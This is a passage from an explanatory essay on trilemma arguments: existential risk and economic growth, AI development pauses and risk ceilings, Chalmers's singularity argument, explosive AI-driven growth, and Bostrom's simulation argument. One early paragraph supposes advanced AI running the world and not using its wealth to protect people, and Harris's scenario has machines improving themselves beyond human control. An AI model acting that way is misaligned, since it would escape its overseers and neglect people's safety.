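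The argument that economic growth will reduce existential risk also assumes that somebody can buy safety on behalf of the whole world. According to a forum discussion of the 2020 paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that its model treats policy on existential risk as a single collective decision by humanity. Bostrom's hypothesis is about a world that cannot make such decisions, in which each country wants to be safe but gains by letting others pay for it. If Bostrom is right, growing richer would not be enough, and reducing risk would also depend on better governance.

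Finally, humans might not control how wealth is used. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a future in which advanced AI runs the world and does nothing to reduce existential risk. Faster growth then increases the yearly risk of extinction, because nobody uses the extra wealth to protect people.

### Whether stopping would be safe

Whether stopping dangerous development keeps risk from accumulating depends on where the risk comes from. Some risk comes from having a technology. Somebody might use existing nuclear weapons, for example, even if nobody is inventing new ones. If all risk is of this kind, permanent stagnation is eventually fatal, because the yearly risk never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth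 century again, and repeating this enough times would presumably end in disaster.

If risk depends only on the current stage of technology, faster progress can only help or make no difference, since people spend less time at each dangerous stage. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. However, the argument for acceleration applies to technology as a whole, so it doesn't support speeding up AI while the means of controlling it advance at their old pace.

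Other risks come from developing something new, with each step like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette. Going faster then brings the dangerous steps sooner without changing their number, and stopping avoids them. There may also be a last dangerous step. If AI development involves twenty steps that each carry a 1 per cent risk, the total risk is about 18 per cent, however many thousands of years follow. The claim that catastrophe becomes nearly certain assumes that there is no last dangerous step.

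AI probably involves both kinds of risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the risk of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the risk of advancing to a stronger one. A pause stops only the second. Gan examines a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit the risk that each leading company may create, for example to 1 per cent a month. At this limit, one company would create a risk of about 11 per cent in a year, and three companies about 30 per cent, so even a monthly limit that sounds strict is tolerable only for a short time.

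Gan also calculates how fast the risk would have to fall. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the risk from the strongest model would be 57 times a limit of roughly this size if nobody did any safety research. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, the risk would halve every 2.9 months and take at least 17 months to reach the limit. The company has at most 30 months before a rival catches up. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it were half as productive as assumed, reaching the limit would take 34 months and the company would miss the deadline.

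## Arguments from continued progress and economic growth

Some trilemmas start from continued progress rather than an estimate of risk. If AI keeps improving, however slowly, it seems it must eventually surpass people unless something stops it. In a similar argument about the economy, growth can't last at today's rate, so it must stop, speed up or end in disaster. Both arguments depend on what happens when a trend continues for a very long time.

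### Two doors

In *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2016) asks his audience to imagine two doors. Behind the first, computer hardware and software permanently stop improving. Behind the second, people keep improving their machines until they build some that are smarter than themselves. Those machines then improve themselves, and people may lose control of the process. Harris thinks intelligence is so valuable that people will keep improving AI unless something like a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid stops them, so both doors are unwelcome.

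In his TED talk, Harris says that anyone who doubts that people will build superintelligent AI must reject one of three assumptions: that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will continue to improve their machines, or that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. He adds that the rate of progress doesn't matter, because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

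The first door leaves out the possibility that technologies stall without a disaster on that scale. People might ban further development, or each improvement might come to cost more than it is worth. The claim that any progress is enough has a more basic problem, which is that AI can plateau below the level of the best human even if progress never stops. Suppose that the best human scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and the best AI scores 75. The AI gains 10 points in the first year, and each later year's gain is half the previous one. Its score keeps rising, to 85, 90, 92.5 and so on, but the gains never total 20, so it never reaches 95. All three of Harris's assumptions hold in this example, yet no AI ever matches the best human.

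The argument's unstated premise is that the gains do not shrink so quickly that their sum stays too small for AI to surpass people. If the AI instead gains 10 points in the first year, 10/2 in the second, 10/3 in the third, and so on, its total gain passes 20 points in the fourth year and eventually passes any number, but takes 12,367 years to reach 100. The rate of progress therefore affects both whether AI surpasses people and when.

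Harris partly answers this by arguing that a machine could surpass people through speed alone. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT could do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. An AI stuck at 95 points might still outperform everyone. But a machine may need many circuit operations to do what a brain does in one step. Faster thinking also wouldn't make clinical trials or factory construction a million times faster.

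### Superintelligence "absent defeaters"

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a more careful version of the argument. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" means one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises, each with the proviso "absent defeaters":

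1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, it will take only decades more to reach AI++.

It follows that AI++ will arrive within centuries, with the same proviso. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Chalmers discusses four kinds:

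- Disasters, such as a nuclear war that destroys much of our technology.
- Limited resources, such as energy or money.
- Disinclination, if people or AI systems do not want to create more intelligent successors.
- Active prevention, by legal, financial or military means.

Chalmers considers disinclination and prevention the most likely defeaters. For instance, an AI+ might decide that creating its own replacement is not in its interest.

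In a commentary on a lecture by Chalmers, published by the IEET, a technology ethics institute, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complains that "absent defeaters" means absent anything that may get in the way. If so, the argument would reduce to the tautology that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. But Chalmers's paper defines defeaters more narrowly, to cover only cases where a system could create something more intelligent and doesn't. If humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence, or cannot build anything smarter than themselves, or each generation of AI improves on the last by less and less, then one of the premises is false. The argument also matters little if the ability that grows, such as programming, does not bring other important abilities with it. Chalmers has to argue against all of these possibilities, so the conclusion isn't trivial.

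Limited resources blur the distinction between lacking a capacity and being prevented from using it, as Chalmers acknowledges in a footnote. If AI developers cannot get enough chips, one could say either that they have the capacity to build AI++ but circumstances prevent them from using it, or that they never had the capacity. On the first reading, the conclusion still holds during a chip shortage, but only because it leaves open whether superintelligence will arrive when chips are limited.

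The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's own example of how this could fail is the series of shrinking gains, in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might allow only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. If these percentages compound, the total increase never exceeds about 21 per cent, whereas AI++ might require something like a hundred times human intelligence.

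Chalmers replies that a 10 per cent increase would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to a next step of more than 10 per cent. Even among humans, a fairly small difference in design ability separates Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, from an average person, who invents nothing comparable. The example shows that small differences in ability can have large effects, but not that the next step will be as easy as the last. Turing and the average person faced the same problems, while each generation of AI would face problems its predecessors could not solve.

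Percentages of intelligence also mean little without a way to measure it. Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Progress that seems to slow on one scale can also be steady on another. If an AI's error rate on a test falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5 per cent, its score rises by less each time and can never pass 100 per cent. But the AI halves its errors at every step, which could reasonably count as steady progress. Shrinking gains on a test are therefore weak evidence that AI will level off. The counterexample only shows that continued progress doesn't guarantee superintelligence.

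### Ten thousand years of growth

Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, a 2021 essay, applies similar reasoning to the economy. Suppose that the world economy grows by 2 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it is larger by a factor of

1.02^8,200 ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

A high estimate of our galaxy's mass is 4.5 × 10¹² times that of the Sun, or about 9 × 10⁴² kilograms. Dividing this by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest atom, gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. Even if people could use all of them, each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. They could not get more atoms from outside the galaxy, because it is more than 100,000 light-years across and nothing travels faster than light.

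The conclusion does not depend much on the exact numbers. If people had a million times as many atoms, growth at 2 per cent could continue for only another 700 years. Magnus Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, describes an older version of the argument by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the economy doubles every 15 years and grows by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years. Vinding also reports the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation that if energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, solar panels would have to cover all the Earth's land within 350 years, and people would need the Sun's entire output within about 1,350 years.

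Karnofsky concludes that growth will slow down or end (stagnation), accelerate until it reaches the limits (explosion), or end in a catastrophe from which the economy never recovers (collapse), though the essay adds, "Or maybe something else will happen." These outcomes are not exclusive, because an explosion must also end. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about 20. Stagnation need not be bad, since an economy that grew at 2 per cent a year for another thousand years and then stopped would be about 400 million times as large as today's.

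A common objection is that economic value does not have to grow in proportion to matter. An email can replace a letter and uses far fewer atoms, and a better algorithm can be worth a great deal without using more material than the old one. People may keep finding more valuable ways to arrange the same atoms. The same objection applies to Murphy's limits, because an economy can grow faster than its energy use.

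Karnofsky answers in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Suppose someone discovers an experience worth 10⁸⁵ dollars. If one person had it, the economy would be large enough while using only the atoms of one human body. But 10⁸⁵ dollars is about 10⁷¹ times the value of everything the world now produces in a year. Roughly speaking, someone who values their own life at no more than a year of world output should then accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having the experience.

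Karnofsky also imagines a "perfect year" in which every second is worth as much as the world's entire annual output today. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having such a year, growth at 2 per cent would reach that level of value in 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to be some 20 billion times better still. The essay uses 3 × 10⁸ seconds per year, which is ten times too many, but because growth is exponential, correcting this only shortens the time to about 9,000 years.

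The reply makes endless growth look very implausible, but it rests on a judgement about how much anyone could value an experience, not on a law of physics. Karnofsky accepts this and says the argument was never meant as a mathematical proof. The reply also assumes that 2 per cent growth means 2 per cent more of whatever is truly valuable, but official statistics might continue to show growth for other reasons.

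### From ten thousand years to this century

The calculation supports the claim that growth at the present rate will end within about ten thousand years. Karnofsky uses it to begin his case for a much stronger claim, that this century is remarkable. His essay says that ours will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, because growth at 2 per cent can last for only 82 centuries. But that could be true even if the next 81 centuries were much like this one. If steady growth were equally likely to end in any of the 82 centuries, the chance of it ending in this one would be 1.2 per cent.

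The argument needs evidence about timing to show that a dramatic change is likely this century. Karnofsky points out that growth has accelerated throughout history, and that steady growth of a few per cent a year is only about two centuries old. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* fits a curve to this longer record, and the curve reaches infinity this century. Karnofsky interprets this as the fastest growth possible before the economy reaches its limits. Vinding objects that the curve fits recent history badly. From 1600 to 1970, growth was almost always faster than the model predicts, and from 1980 to 2019 it was always slower. A trend that lasted thousands of years could resume after faltering for forty, but the argument needs a reason to expect that it would.

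The usual reason to expect much faster growth is AI. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023) defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, the economy doubles about every two years and eight months. At present, an economy that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than twice the output. If AI could do the workers' jobs, investment could double both. A larger economy also produces more ideas, which everyone can use at once, so doubling the inputs could more than double the output, and growth would speed up. New ideas get harder to find, but on the paper's figures growth still accelerates if doubling machines and AI workers would raise output by more than about 60 per cent without any new ideas.

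They also show that growth could be explosive without any new ideas. If the computing hardware to replace one worker costs $15,000, an economy that invests 20 per cent of its income can build AI workers fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year. The $15,000 figure is an estimate based on the computing power of the human brain. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, the economy would have to invest all of its income, according to the same formula. They reply that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, which would offset the tenfold difference in a little over eight years.

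Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to the view that AI will cause explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, AI that seems too unsafe to use, and slow automation. They judge none of them decisive. On energy, they note that people use only about a thousandth as much as reaches the Earth from the Sun. On regulation, they note that Britain tried to protect its industrial technology by banning skilled workers from emigrating, but smugglers defeated the ban. Still, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even. Even if each objection had only an independent 10 per cent chance of being right, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one of the nine was. They warn against treating the objections as independent, though, because several depend on how much the tasks that AI cannot do would hold back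 the rest of the economy.

In their simplest model of this bottleneck, automating 90 per cent of tasks could multiply output by 100. If AI automates only 75 per cent, and the remaining tasks are harder to do without, output grows eightfold. Whether either increase is explosive depends on how long it takes. A hundredfold increase requires growth of at least 30 per cent a year only if it happens within about 17 years. Over 80 years, it requires about 6 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but not explosive.

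The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that such results follow trivially from assuming that an economy can accumulate workers without limit. Somebody also has to consume what AI produces. As automated goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on things that still need human labour, which is why child care has become more expensive while televisions have become cheaper. The essay predicts that AI will accelerate growth temporarily, possibly dramatically, but not sustain it at 30 per cent. It also calls the models "knife-edge", meaning that a tiny change in one number turns explosive growth into ordinary growth. This is unfair to Erdil and Besiroglu, whose result holds for a range of values. A stronger objection is that economists measured those values in an economy run by people, and nobody knows whether they would apply to one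 run by machines.

### What the economy shows so far

By late 2026 the AI boom showed mainly in spending. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that US spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* presents a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 per cent of US GDP a year. Vinding cited DeepMind's loss of $572 million in 2018 as a sign that the growth of spending on AI was unsustainable, but the spending since then weakens that argument.

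The effect on output is much smaller. Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate how much the data-centre boom has added to GDP. He estimates that the buildout made US GDP about 0.3 per cent higher in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6 per cent higher including the accompanying stock market boom. These figures are the total effect so far, not a yearly addition to growth. Data-centre spending above its earlier trend had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP, but Furman assumes that three quarters of it went on imports, which do not add to US output.

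The newer estimate differs from an earlier calculation of Furman's because it accounts for the lower imports and interest rates the US would have had without the boom. The earlier calculation simply left spending on data centres and information technology out of the total, which gave an annual US growth rate of only 0.1 per cent in early 2025 (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise find that AI investment contributed less to US growth once they subtract imports.

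Furman's estimate covers the effect of building and financing AI. It deliberately excludes AI's effect on productivity, which he considers "debatable and not large". Other recent evidence also suggests that this effect is small. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, find only small effects on productivity and attribute its recent pickup mainly to causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour rose by about 2.5 per cent in the year to early 2026, but that a measure correcting for how hard firms were using their existing workers and equipment rose by only 0.07 per cent. In an interview with Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, Furman predicts that AI will help raise productivity growth from 1.5 to about 2.5 per cent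 a year, not to the 10 per cent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

These findings are evidence against predictions that AI would transform the economy by 2026, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of the century. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth stays modest while important tasks still need people and becomes very fast when AI takes over the last of them. Both believers and sceptics would therefore predict small effects today, so a better test is whether AI is speeding up its own development.

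Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong that feedback would have to be for growth to accelerate. They ask how much faster AI algorithms improve when they are already 1 per cent better, with the number of researchers and chips held fixed. If the algorithms improve less than 1 per cent faster, growth gradually slows. If they improve exactly 1 per cent faster, growth is exponential, and if they improve more than 1 per cent faster, growth keeps accelerating.

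These possibilities can look alike for years. Suppose the efficiency of algorithms initially grows by 10 per cent a year, and the answer is 0.5, 1 or 1.5 per cent. After ten years, efficiency has risen by a factor of 2.25, 2.7 or 4. After twenty years, it has risen by a factor of 4 in the first case and 7.4 in the second. In the third it has become infinite, so the process must have reached some limit that the model omits. Even in the slowest case efficiency never levels off, and it reaches 36 times its starting value after a century. Diminishing returns of this kind would delay the outcome behind Harris's second door but not prevent it. A series like 10, 5, 2.5 would require returns that keep getting worse.

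Cunningham and colleagues calculate that growth would keep accelerating on its own if each one-unit rise on an index of AI capability made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, but the figure has been rising, and they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. They also reject the statistician I. J. Good's claim, whose reasoning Chalmers builds on, that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Shortages of computing power for experiments, of data or of human judgement could weaken the feedback just as AI gets better at research. Nor would a brief acceleration show that an explosion will follow, since, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out, a larger gain in one generation of AI does not necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

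Faster AI research might not speed up economic growth at all. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad abilities that most work requires. If only the narrow abilities accelerated, AI could improve very quickly by the field's own measures while the world economy kept growing by 2 or 3 per cent a year. Karnofsky's limit would then still be thousands of years away.

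## The simulation argument

The arguments from growth ask how long a civilisation can keep improving its technology. Nick Bostrom's simulation argument asks what follows if some civilisations continue until they reach the limits set by physics. Such a civilisation would have enormous computing power. It might use a little of it for "ancestor simulations", which are simulations of its own history detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

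1. Almost no civilisations at our stage reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations, so we almost certainly do too.

A mature civilisation (Bostrom's word is "posthuman") has developed the technologies that we can already see are physically possible. The first horn is unwelcome because the most likely reason for never reaching maturity is extinction. The second is less alarming but hard to explain, since it requires nearly every mature civilisation to choose not to run many simulations of its ancestors. If the argument works, our descendants have a significant chance of running many such simulations only if we live in one ourselves.

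### Counting simulated people

Bostrom gets his list from a count. Suppose that C civilisations reach our stage, and that on average H people live in each before it matures or dies out. Then C × H people live outside simulations. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that mature, f the fraction of mature ones that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each of these runs. Every simulation replays a whole history and so contains another H people, which makes C × p × f × N × H simulated people. Their share of the total is

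F = CpfNH ÷ (CpfNH + CH) = pfN ÷ (pfN + 1).

Suppose that 1 per cent of civilisations mature, and 1 per cent of those run a million simulations each. Out of 10,000 civilisations, 100 mature and one runs simulations. It creates a million simulated histories, compared with 10,000 real ones, so 99 per cent of all people are simulated.

A million simulations per civilisation may be far too low. Bostrom estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth of its power. At full power, it could run a million such simulations in a second, or about 30 trillion in a year. If every interested civilisation ran 30 trillion, simulated people would be a minority only if fewer than one civilisation in 30 trillion both matured and took an interest. So if N is huge, at least one of the trilemma's three horns must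 hold: p is close to zero, f is close to zero, or F is close to 1.

All three horns can be true at once. This happens, for example, if one civilisation in 100,000 matures, one in 100,000 of those runs simulations, and each of these runs 30 trillion, which makes the product pfN 3,000. So strong evidence that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves would not rule out that we live in a simulation.

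The size of N also makes the second horn hard to establish. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* defends it with philosopher Preston Greene's idea that a civilisation which starts running ancestor simulations risks being shut down if it is itself simulated, since its simulators may not want to run simulations within simulations. Prudent civilisations would therefore abstain. Bostrom answers on *The Simulation Argument*, a website that collects the debate, that nearly all civilisations and nearly all of their members would have to abstain, because a few reckless individuals with good computers could create more people than ever lived outside simulations.

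### What the count assumes

The simulation argument assumes that a mind can run on a computer. Most experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) agree that this is possible in principle. The median probability estimate was 90 per cent, and the most common answer was 100. Many respondents linked experience to how a system is organised, whatever it is made of.

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) rejects the assumption that a simulated mind would be conscious. It argues that simulating a mind does not create one, just as simulating a kidney does not filter blood and simulating a storm does not get the computer wet. But a computer that simulates a game of chess does play chess. The dispute is about whether experience is more like rain or more like chess, so neither comparison settles it. Anyone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that computers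 cannot be conscious should put the chance of being a simulated mind at 90 per cent at most, however many simulations there are.

Biological brains connected to a simulated world would avoid this problem. But somebody would have to grow and feed them, so they are much less likely to outnumber ordinary people. Chalmers (2024) discusses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's doubts about whether such "biosims" are feasible, and about whether anyone would have a motive to run simulations at all.

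The argument also assumes that there will be enough computing power. In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued that physical limits make it nearly impossible that we live in a simulation. Bostrom (2025) replies in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that these limits would matter only if the simulators had to reproduce the whole universe in detail. They need only make the simulation look real to the people inside, just as a computer game draws only what the player can see. A superintelligent AI could fill in distant stars or the results of an experiment when somebody looked, and edit people's memories if they noticed a mistake.

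Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, objects that such shortcuts save energy but make the software much harder to write, because someone has to specify when a shortcut would be noticeable and what state the simulated world starts in. This difficulty is a reason to doubt that anyone will ever produce a convincing simulation, but a weaker reason to expect only a few, because the software is easy to copy once it exists.

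In his 2022 book *Reality+*, Chalmers deals with such doubts by adding them to Bostrom's list of possibilities. He calls anything that would prevent simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated people a "sim blocker". Civilisations might die out or lose interest, as in Bostrom's first two horns, but it might also be impossible for simulated people to be conscious, or convincing simulations might require too many resources. Chalmers concludes that either there is a sim blocker or we are probably simulated. This conclusion is more likely to be true than Bostrom's because it allows for his assumptions being false. It is also less surprising, since a reader who thinks that machines can't be conscious can accept it without changing their views.

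The assumptions matter more than the formula, which would work just as well for other subjects. Bostrom describes a "terraformation argument", on which either almost no civilisations become able to seed planets with life, or almost none of those choose to, or we almost certainly live on a seeded planet. Its assumptions are much less well supported. For example, we know roughly how old the universe is, and earlier civilisations may not have had time to seed many planets.

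### A gap in the formula

Eight years after the original paper, Bostrom and Kulczycki reported in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011) that the derivation contains a mistake. It uses the same average population, H, for civilisations that run simulations and for all others. H cancels out of the formula only because the two averages are assumed to be equal, but they could differ.

Suppose there are 100 civilisations. One never matures but lasts so long that 10¹⁸ people live in it. The other 99 mature after only 10¹¹ people each, and each runs 1,000 simulations of its history. Then p is 99 per cent, f is 100 per cent and N is 1,000, so the formula gives a simulated share of 99.9 per cent. But there are about 10¹⁶ simulated people and slightly more than 10¹⁸ real ones, so the true share is about 1 per cent. All three horns are therefore false in this case, because nearly all civilisations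 mature, all of those run simulations, and hardly anyone is simulated.

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first adds the premise that civilisations that run few or no simulations do not have astronomically more inhabitants before maturity than those that run many. As an illustration, they take "astronomically more" to mean a million times more. If a typical simulating civilisation has about 100 billion inhabitants before it matures, the premise would be false only if the others averaged more than 10¹⁷. With 20 billion people in each generation, reaching that number would take five million generations, or about 100 million years. They think a species would almost certainly mature or die out sooner.

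The second repair counts only people whose place in history resembles ours. Bostrom and Kulczycki rank everyone by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Only one person in each history can be number one billion, so in the example above at most 100 real people have that rank, while 99,000 simulated people do. For someone who knows they have that rank, the probability of being simulated is therefore about 99.9 per cent again, because the rest of the long-lived civilisation's vast population no longer counts.

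This repair fails if we know something else about ourselves that is much more common among real people than simulated ones. Suppose we knew that simulators always switch off a simulated civilisation that has not built its own simulations within a few years of that processor. Decades have passed and we are still here, so we would probably be real. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no such evidence. Wehr thinks they overlook some, such as our nuclear arsenals, which make our civilisation more likely to destroy itself before it can simulate anyone. But a civilisation that survived a dangerous period might well simulate that period, so it is unclear how strongly this evidence suggests that we are real.

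Wehr also found a mistake in the first repair by translating it into formal logic. The proof in the appendix does not use the premise stated in the text. With the stated premise, N has to be much larger. Suppose, as in Bostrom and Kulczycki's illustration, that "almost no" means 1 per cent and "almost all" means 99 per cent. If 1 per cent of civilisations mature and 1 per cent of those run simulations, there are 9,999 other civilisations for each one that does. If each of these has a million times as many people, the simulators need about

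99 × 9,999 × 1,000,000 ≈ 990 billion

simulations each before 99 per cent of people are simulated. Bostrom's planetary computer could do this in under twelve days, so the larger number does not refute the argument. But it changes the second horn, which now holds if almost no mature civilisation runs 990 billion simulations of its own past. That is much easier to believe than that almost none runs "a significant number".

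Wehr therefore recommends stating the numbers and making the new premise a fourth horn, the possibility that people in our position are more common in civilisations that run few simulations. In one version, the first horn is that humanity has at least a 99 per cent chance of never maturing, and the third is only that we are more likely simulated than not. The second then holds if most mature civilisations run fewer than 200 simulations. Wehr suspects that most do, because a faithful simulation of history would make conscious people suffer all its tortures again, and most people in an advanced civilisation would find that appalling.

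Bostrom derived his trilemma from a formula, so anyone could put numbers into the formula and compare the result with a direct count. A mismatch revealed the hidden premise, and the algebra showed how large the difference in populations must be before the trilemma fails. When the doubtful step is a change of wording, as with "alignment solved" in place of "powerful and harmless", critics can find the gap but can't calculate how much it matters.

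### From a fraction to a belief

Even if 99 per cent of people are simulated, we need a further premise to conclude that each of us should be 99 per cent confident of being simulated. Bostrom calls this premise the "bland indifference principle". Under this principle, if you know what fraction of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing about your own experiences makes you more or less likely to be one of them, your confidence that you are simulated should equal that fraction.

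A common objection, which the podcaster Joe Rogan pressed on Bostrom in an interview, is that we might be the original people, living before anyone has built a simulation. Bostrom agrees that we might be, but if everyone with experiences like ours believed this, almost everyone would be wrong.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson, in *Are You a Sim?* (2003), accepts that simulated people will probably outnumber humans and disputes only this last step. Suppose that last night you stubbed your toe while rocking in a chair, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument. Define a "suman" as either a human who has had such an evening or a simulated person who has not. Such evenings are so rare that nearly all sumans are simulated people and nearly all simulated people are sumans. If 90 per cent of people are simulated, then roughly 90 per cent are sumans. Under the principle, you should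 be about 90 per cent confident that you are simulated and about as confident that you are a suman, so you should be at least 80 per cent confident that you are both. But a simulated suman has not had such an evening, so you would have to be at least 80 per cent confident that you didn't have the evening you remember.

Bostrom replies that Weatherson misreads the principle, which applies only when you have no information about which of the people in question you are. You do have information about whether you are a suman, because you remember the evening. Among people who have had such an evening, the sumans are the humans, so the contradiction disappears if we count only people who share your evidence. Weatherson's example therefore does not refute the principle, but it does show that the fraction of all people who are simulated is the wrong one to use.

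It is harder to say who shares your evidence. Weatherson points out that on some theories of knowledge, a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from a simulated person who has the same experience, even if neither can tell the difference. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, gives a more troublesome example. We ordinarily claim to know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. Simulators would probably save money by making their worlds only look that way, so if the universe's actual vastness is part of our evidence, few simulated people share it. Thomas tentatively suggests either that only the appearance counts as evidence, or that we don't know the universe is vast if we have good reason to suspect we are simulated.

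In 2013 the philosopher Jonathan Birch objected that the argument depends on "selective scepticism", because it requires us to trust our evidence about the physical limits of computers while doubting our evidence that we are made of flesh and blood. If we live in a simulation, the physics we observe may be quite unlike the physics of the world containing the computer that runs it, in which case we have no idea how many simulations that computer can run.

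In the FAQ, Bostrom answers the objection by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, the third horn is true. If we aren't, our physics is reliable and the original reasoning applies, so one of the horns is true either way. This works if the third horn can mean either that we are simulated or that most people are, but either claim can be true without the other. If we are real, the reasoning shows at most that we may be rare exceptions in a world of simulated people, and if we are simulated, ours might be the only simulation ever run. The reply therefore preserves the conclusion that at least one horn is true, but it doesn't show how confident we should be that we are simulated.

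### How likely the third horn is

People often retell the trilemma as an argument for its third horn. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, omits the other two horns and reports only that simulated beings would vastly outnumber biological ones, so you are far more likely to be simulated. Bostrom himself wrote in 2009 that "we are probably not simulated". The FAQ gives the third horn a "substantial probability" but no number, because there is little evidence for or against any of the three. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* reports earlier estimates of about 20 per cent by Bostrom and about 25 per cent by Chalmers.

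The astronomer Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, tries to calculate the probability. Kipping merges the first two horns into one hypothesis, that nobody ever simulates conscious beings, and gives it the same probability as the hypothesis that somebody does. If nobody does, we are certainly real. If somebody does, there is one real world and some number n of simulated ones, and we are equally likely to be in any of them. The chance that we are simulated is then

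½ × n ÷ (n + 1),

which is 49.5 per cent for 100 simulated worlds and never reaches one half. This is a good answer to Elon Musk, who put the odds that we live in the real world at one in billions. Odds like that ignore the possibility that nobody runs simulations.

The figure of one half, though, comes almost entirely from merging two of the horns. Someone who divided their confidence equally among the three would get just under one third. Kipping also treats the horns as mutually exclusive, but even if nearly all civilisations died out, a few survivors could simulate most of the people who ever live. We could therefore be simulated even if almost no civilisations run simulations, though not if none do.

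Thomas argues for a much higher probability and does not need to assume that most people are simulated. He asks what we should expect if we are real, since our evidence about computers and human motives is then reliable. Suppose that, if we are real, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody ever simulates people like us and a 10 per cent chance that there will be 100 simulated people for every real one. Compared with being real in a world with simulations, being real in a world without them is nine times as likely, and being simulated is 100 times as likely. The odds that we are simulated are therefore 100 to 10 (nine plus one), or about 91 per cent.

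Kipping's method gives a very different answer for the same figures. If 10 per cent is the overall probability that somebody runs the simulations, instead of the probability given that we are real, the chance that we are simulated is 10 per cent of 100/101, or 9.9 per cent. The rest of the calculation is the same in both methods, so the dispute is about which probability we can estimate from our evidence.

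Both choices have strange consequences. On Kipping's approach, someone who discovered that they were real would have to lower the probability of future simulations from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, despite learning nothing new about computers or people's motives. On Thomas's, someone who thinks that simulations are unlikely if we are real must think it about 92 per cent likely overall that somebody runs them. Thomas has the better case for his starting point, because what we know about computers is a guide to the real world only if we live in it. But his result also requires a group of people that is broad enough to include many simulated ones and narrow enough to capture all our relevant evidence, and he admits that these requirements are in tension.

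The same choice determines what we should conclude if we started running ancestor simulations ourselves. Kipping calculates that we would then almost certainly be simulated, because we would have refuted the hypothesis that nobody runs simulations. Thomas, following the philosopher Peter Lewis, replies that running simulations could be evidence that we are real. If a real civilisation creates 100 simulated worlds and each of those creates 100 more, 99 per cent of simulated worlds contain no simulations. Bostrom likewise expects simulators to save computing power by stopping simulated civilisations from running many simulations of their own. If a real civilisation had a 10 per cent chance of running simulations and a simulated one had a 1 per cent chance, finding ourselves running them would divide the odds that we are simulated by ten.

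## Mathematical results presented as trilemmas

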